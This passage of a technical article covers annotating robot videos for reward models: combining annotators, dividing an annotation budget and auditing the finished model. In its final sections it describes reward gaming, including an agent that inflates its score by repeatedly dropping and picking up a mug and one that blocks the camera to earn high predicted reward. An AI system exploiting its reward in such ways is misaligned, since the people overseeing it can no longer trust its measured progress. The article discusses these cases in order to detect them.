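The volunteer could judge each of the dog's moves, but in most unmarked stretches of robot video nothing happens. The model suits cases where a log confirms that something happened. Suppose the log shows the gripper opening and the annotator made no mark. If annotators mark 90 per cent of placements and 30 per cent of drops, and the two are equally common, the probability that the robot dropped the object is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88 per cent. The project could send such moments to a reviewer.

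### Newer methods

Recent robot reward models rely less on correcting the loss for silence and more on asking annotators for clearer information. Nie and colleagues turn each annotated regression into a constraint on order. If $p_a$ is the predicted progress just before a drop and $p_r$ the prediction after recovery, each frame t that shows the lost state adds

$$\ell_t = \max\left(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\right)^2$$

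where m is a margin. With predictions of 0.60 before the drop and 0.55 after recovery, and a margin of 0.10, any frame of the regression that scores above 0.45 adds to the loss. Nobody has to say how much progress the robot lost. Exact boundaries also matter less, because the comparison uses only frames in which the loss is visible.

To test this, they trained simulated robots on four tasks with different reward models. The average success rate during training was 36.7 per cent with elapsed-time labels plus order constraints, 19.6 per cent with elapsed-time labels alone, and 19.4 per cent when preferences between whole recordings replaced the constraints. With the same mix of recordings but no constraints, it was 19.1 per cent, so the benefit didn't come merely from including more failures.

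Training on order constraints alone produced predictions that varied by only 0.002 within a recording, too little to guide a robot. Even the combined model satisfied only 54 per cent of the constraints on new recordings with unrecovered regressions, compared with 42 per cent for elapsed time alone.

Missed events still cause labeling errors. A successful recording with no annotated events gets progress labels based on elapsed time, so if annotators miss a drop and recovery, the reward model learns that progress rose throughout. The robots also receive a separate reward for completing the task, which limits the effect of these errors.

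Other systems try to repair annotations before training. In *FailureGen* (2026), AI models propose task phases, failures and recoveries from overlapping windows of video. Separate review passes then check for missed events, and people handle unresolved cases. The software also checks that labels cover the timeline where they should, which leaves fewer ambiguous gaps.

*Loss Knows Best* (2026) detects wrong labels by tracking the training loss of each video frame. In surgical videos, for example, correctly labelled frames soon reach a low loss, while mislabelled ones keep a high loss through much of training. This should help find accidental clicks and reversed signs, but it could backfire when annotators tend to miss the same kind of event. If they leave 80 per cent of plug insertions unmarked, the network learns that an insertion normally has no mark, and the high-loss frames are those from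 the 20 per cent of insertions that annotators marked correctly.

### Combining several annotators

When three people annotate the same episode, the project first pairs their marks within a tolerance and then decides which to keep. A majority vote keeps an event that at least two people marked. If each marks it independently with probability d, the vote keeps it with probability

$$3d^2(1-d) + d^3$$

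The union keeps any event that at least one annotator marked, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − d)³. The table applies both rules to the earlier batch of 30 obvious and 30 subtle events. It assumes that each annotator also makes three false marks that nobody else makes.

| Rule | Obvious event kept | Subtle event kept | Real events marked | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.95 | 0.20 | 34.5 | 3 |
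| Majority of three | 0.99 | 0.10 | 32.9 | 0 |
| Union of three | 1.00 | 0.49 | 44.6 | 9 |

The majority vote costs three times as much as a single annotator and finds fewer events. It removes the false marks but halves the detection rate for subtle events. The union finds ten more events than one annotator but adds six more false marks, which raises the share of marks that are false from 8 to 17 per cent.

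The rule for combining annotators' marks also affects the learned reward. With C = 1, a subtle event's gain is 0.06 with one annotator, 0.03 with a majority vote and 0.21 with the union. But the union also raises the gain for obvious events, which is still about 30 times the gain for subtle ones. A project that uses the union should therefore also stop penalizing unreviewed silences.

Majority votes suit simpler questions. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a reward model that detects defects in AI-generated robot videos. The model trains on one annotation per video, while a majority of three annotators decides the labels for the final human evaluation, where each annotator judges a whole video and doesn't have to find a moment in it.

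*FLORA* (2026) uses a rule closer to the union. Its annotators list each action in an episode with its times and outcome, and where two actions overlap, the worse label applies. A project could apply a similar rule across annotators, keeping every regression that anyone marked but counting progress only where two people marked it. This would make sense if missed regressions are the greater danger, as when an agent can earn reward by repeatedly dropping and picking up the same mug.

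A third approach estimates each annotator's error rates and weights their marks accordingly. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess about which events are real, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each annotator misses events or marks ones that didn't happen. It then uses those rates to update the probability that each event is real, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

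In the example, only one annotator made each of about 21 marks, 12 of them real and 9 false. The union keeps all of these marks and the majority vote discards them all. If one annotator made seven of the nine false marks, that annotator's lone marks would be right 36 per cent of the time and the other annotators' lone marks 80 per cent, so using each annotator's error rate could help a great deal.

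Those rates are hard to estimate from agreement alone. A model with a single detection rate per annotator, fitted to this batch, would estimate that rate at about 0.92 and classify about 97 per cent of the lone marks as mistakes. Like capture-recapture, it goes wrong because most of the evidence comes from obvious events. The rates should be estimated from criterion records, separately for each kind of event. Without such records, it is safer to have another person check the lone marks. Checking 21 short clips takes far less time than reviewing whole episodes, and if the checker is right every time, the project keeps all 44.6 real events and no false marks.

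### Dividing a fixed budget

At the pace Cao and colleagues measured for their full protocol, one pass over a five-minute episode takes 7.5 minutes. An exhaustive review takes about two hours, as long as 16 ordinary passes. A budget of 1,000 hours could therefore buy any of the following:

| Plan | Episodes | Annotated twice | Exhaustively reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only new episodes | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
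| Everything twice | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Mixed | 6,000 | 400 | 100 |

The mixed plan is usually the best of the three. Using 6,000 episodes instead of 8,000 increases random error by about 15 per cent, but the 400 repeated episodes would measure the share of marks paired to within about 2 percentage points, assuming the same correlation within episodes as before. If the 100 reviewed episodes contain 200 subtle events, they would measure a detection rate of 20 per cent to within about 6 points, or somewhat more if the events cluster. They also provide the stretches the loss needs, in which the absence of a mark reliably means that no event occurred. Annotating everything twice raises the detection rate for subtle events only to 36 per cent, and gives no estimate of what both annotators missed.

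Some of the reviewed episodes should stay out of training for the final test. The project also needs money for later rounds of annotation. According to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model gives useful judgements only for behaviour close to the current agent's, so a better agent will need new annotations.

New episodes improve a model more when they cover new tasks. When Cao and colleagues increased the number of pretraining tasks from 15 to 200 with the same amount of computing, prediction error on unseen tasks fell by 35 per cent. Increasing the labelled recordings of a single assembly task from 15 to 100 lowered their model's error by 15 per cent for the airplane and 19 per cent for the car. They didn't compare adding recordings with annotating the same ones more carefully.

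Annotating failures can also be quick once a model has broad training. For each of six real-robot tasks, Nie and colleagues adapted their model with five successful recordings and five flawed ones. Marking the events in the flawed recordings took about a minute per task. On three insertion tasks, robots trained for 30 minutes with the resulting reward succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for robots trained with a rival reward model adapted to the same recordings. The two models also differed in their earlier training, so the gap can't be attributed to the annotation alone.

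### Auditing the finished reward model

Low error on ordinary held-out marks is weak evidence that a reward model works, because the same annotators probably missed the same kinds of event in the held-out data as in the training data. The audit needs episodes that experts have reviewed exhaustively and that the model has never seen. A majority vote cannot replace expert review, because it would remove 90 per cent of the subtle events from the test.

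| Test | Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious and subtle events of equal importance | average rise in the score for each | subtle events earn much less |
| Regressions | how often the score falls, and how far | small or missing falls |
| Repeated cycles | score after each pick-up and drop | the score climbs from cycle to cycle |
| Movement or waiting without progress | change in the score | the score rises |

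The first test needs events that matter equally. Placing a part and pushing a plug fully into its socket qualify if the appliance can't work without both. Another option is to film one event from two angles, with the event visible in both videos but much less conspicuous in one. The score should rise by about the same amount in both videos. Sixty events of each kind would be enough to estimate the difference in average rise to within about 0.36 standard deviations.

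A reward model's success at detecting regressions should be compared with chance. Cao and colleagues count a response as correct if the lowest score in the three seconds after a failure begins is below both the last score before it and a later score after recovery. With k scores in those three seconds, random scores would pass with probability k/(k + 2). At about one score per second, k is 3 and the probability is 60 per cent. This measure is the DU in the earlier comparison of labels, so RoboMeter's DU results with its original kind of label (60 and 49 per cent) were no better than chance. An audit should also report the size of the fall, because a tiny dip passes this test but penalises the robot very little.

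Different failures should produce different progress curves. *Robometer* (2026) gives examples in which predicted progress drops sharply after a spill, levels off when the robot stalls, and stays low when the robot competently does the wrong task. These are selected examples, so an audit should report how often each pattern appears across all failures of the corresponding type.

To test whether repeating an action inflates the score, an operator can have the robot pick up and drop a mug ten times in one recording. After each drop, the score should be no higher than at the start. If a pick-up adds 1.11 and a drop subtracts only 0.10, as in the earlier example, the score will be about 10 points higher after ten cycles, even though the mug is back on the table. Looping a video of one cycle is a poorer test because the model may react to the sudden cuts.

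The last test checks whether the score merely follows movement or time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and leaves the stain behind. A score that depends on motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos would still rise. The paper introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 complete robot recordings with natural failures, retries and recoveries. It compares earlier test sets on five properties, including natural failures and labels for lost progress, and finds that none fully provides more than one. A project could start with such a benchmark but would still need its own reviewed episodes to find what its annotators missed.

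Reviewers should repeat the audit after an agent has trained on the reward, using the agent's own episodes. One agent in Xu and Denil's stacking task learned to block the camera's view of every object, which earned a high predicted reward. Recordings made before training would probably not include that behaviour. Reviewers should start with the episodes that the reward model scores highest, because any exploit the agent has found will be among them.
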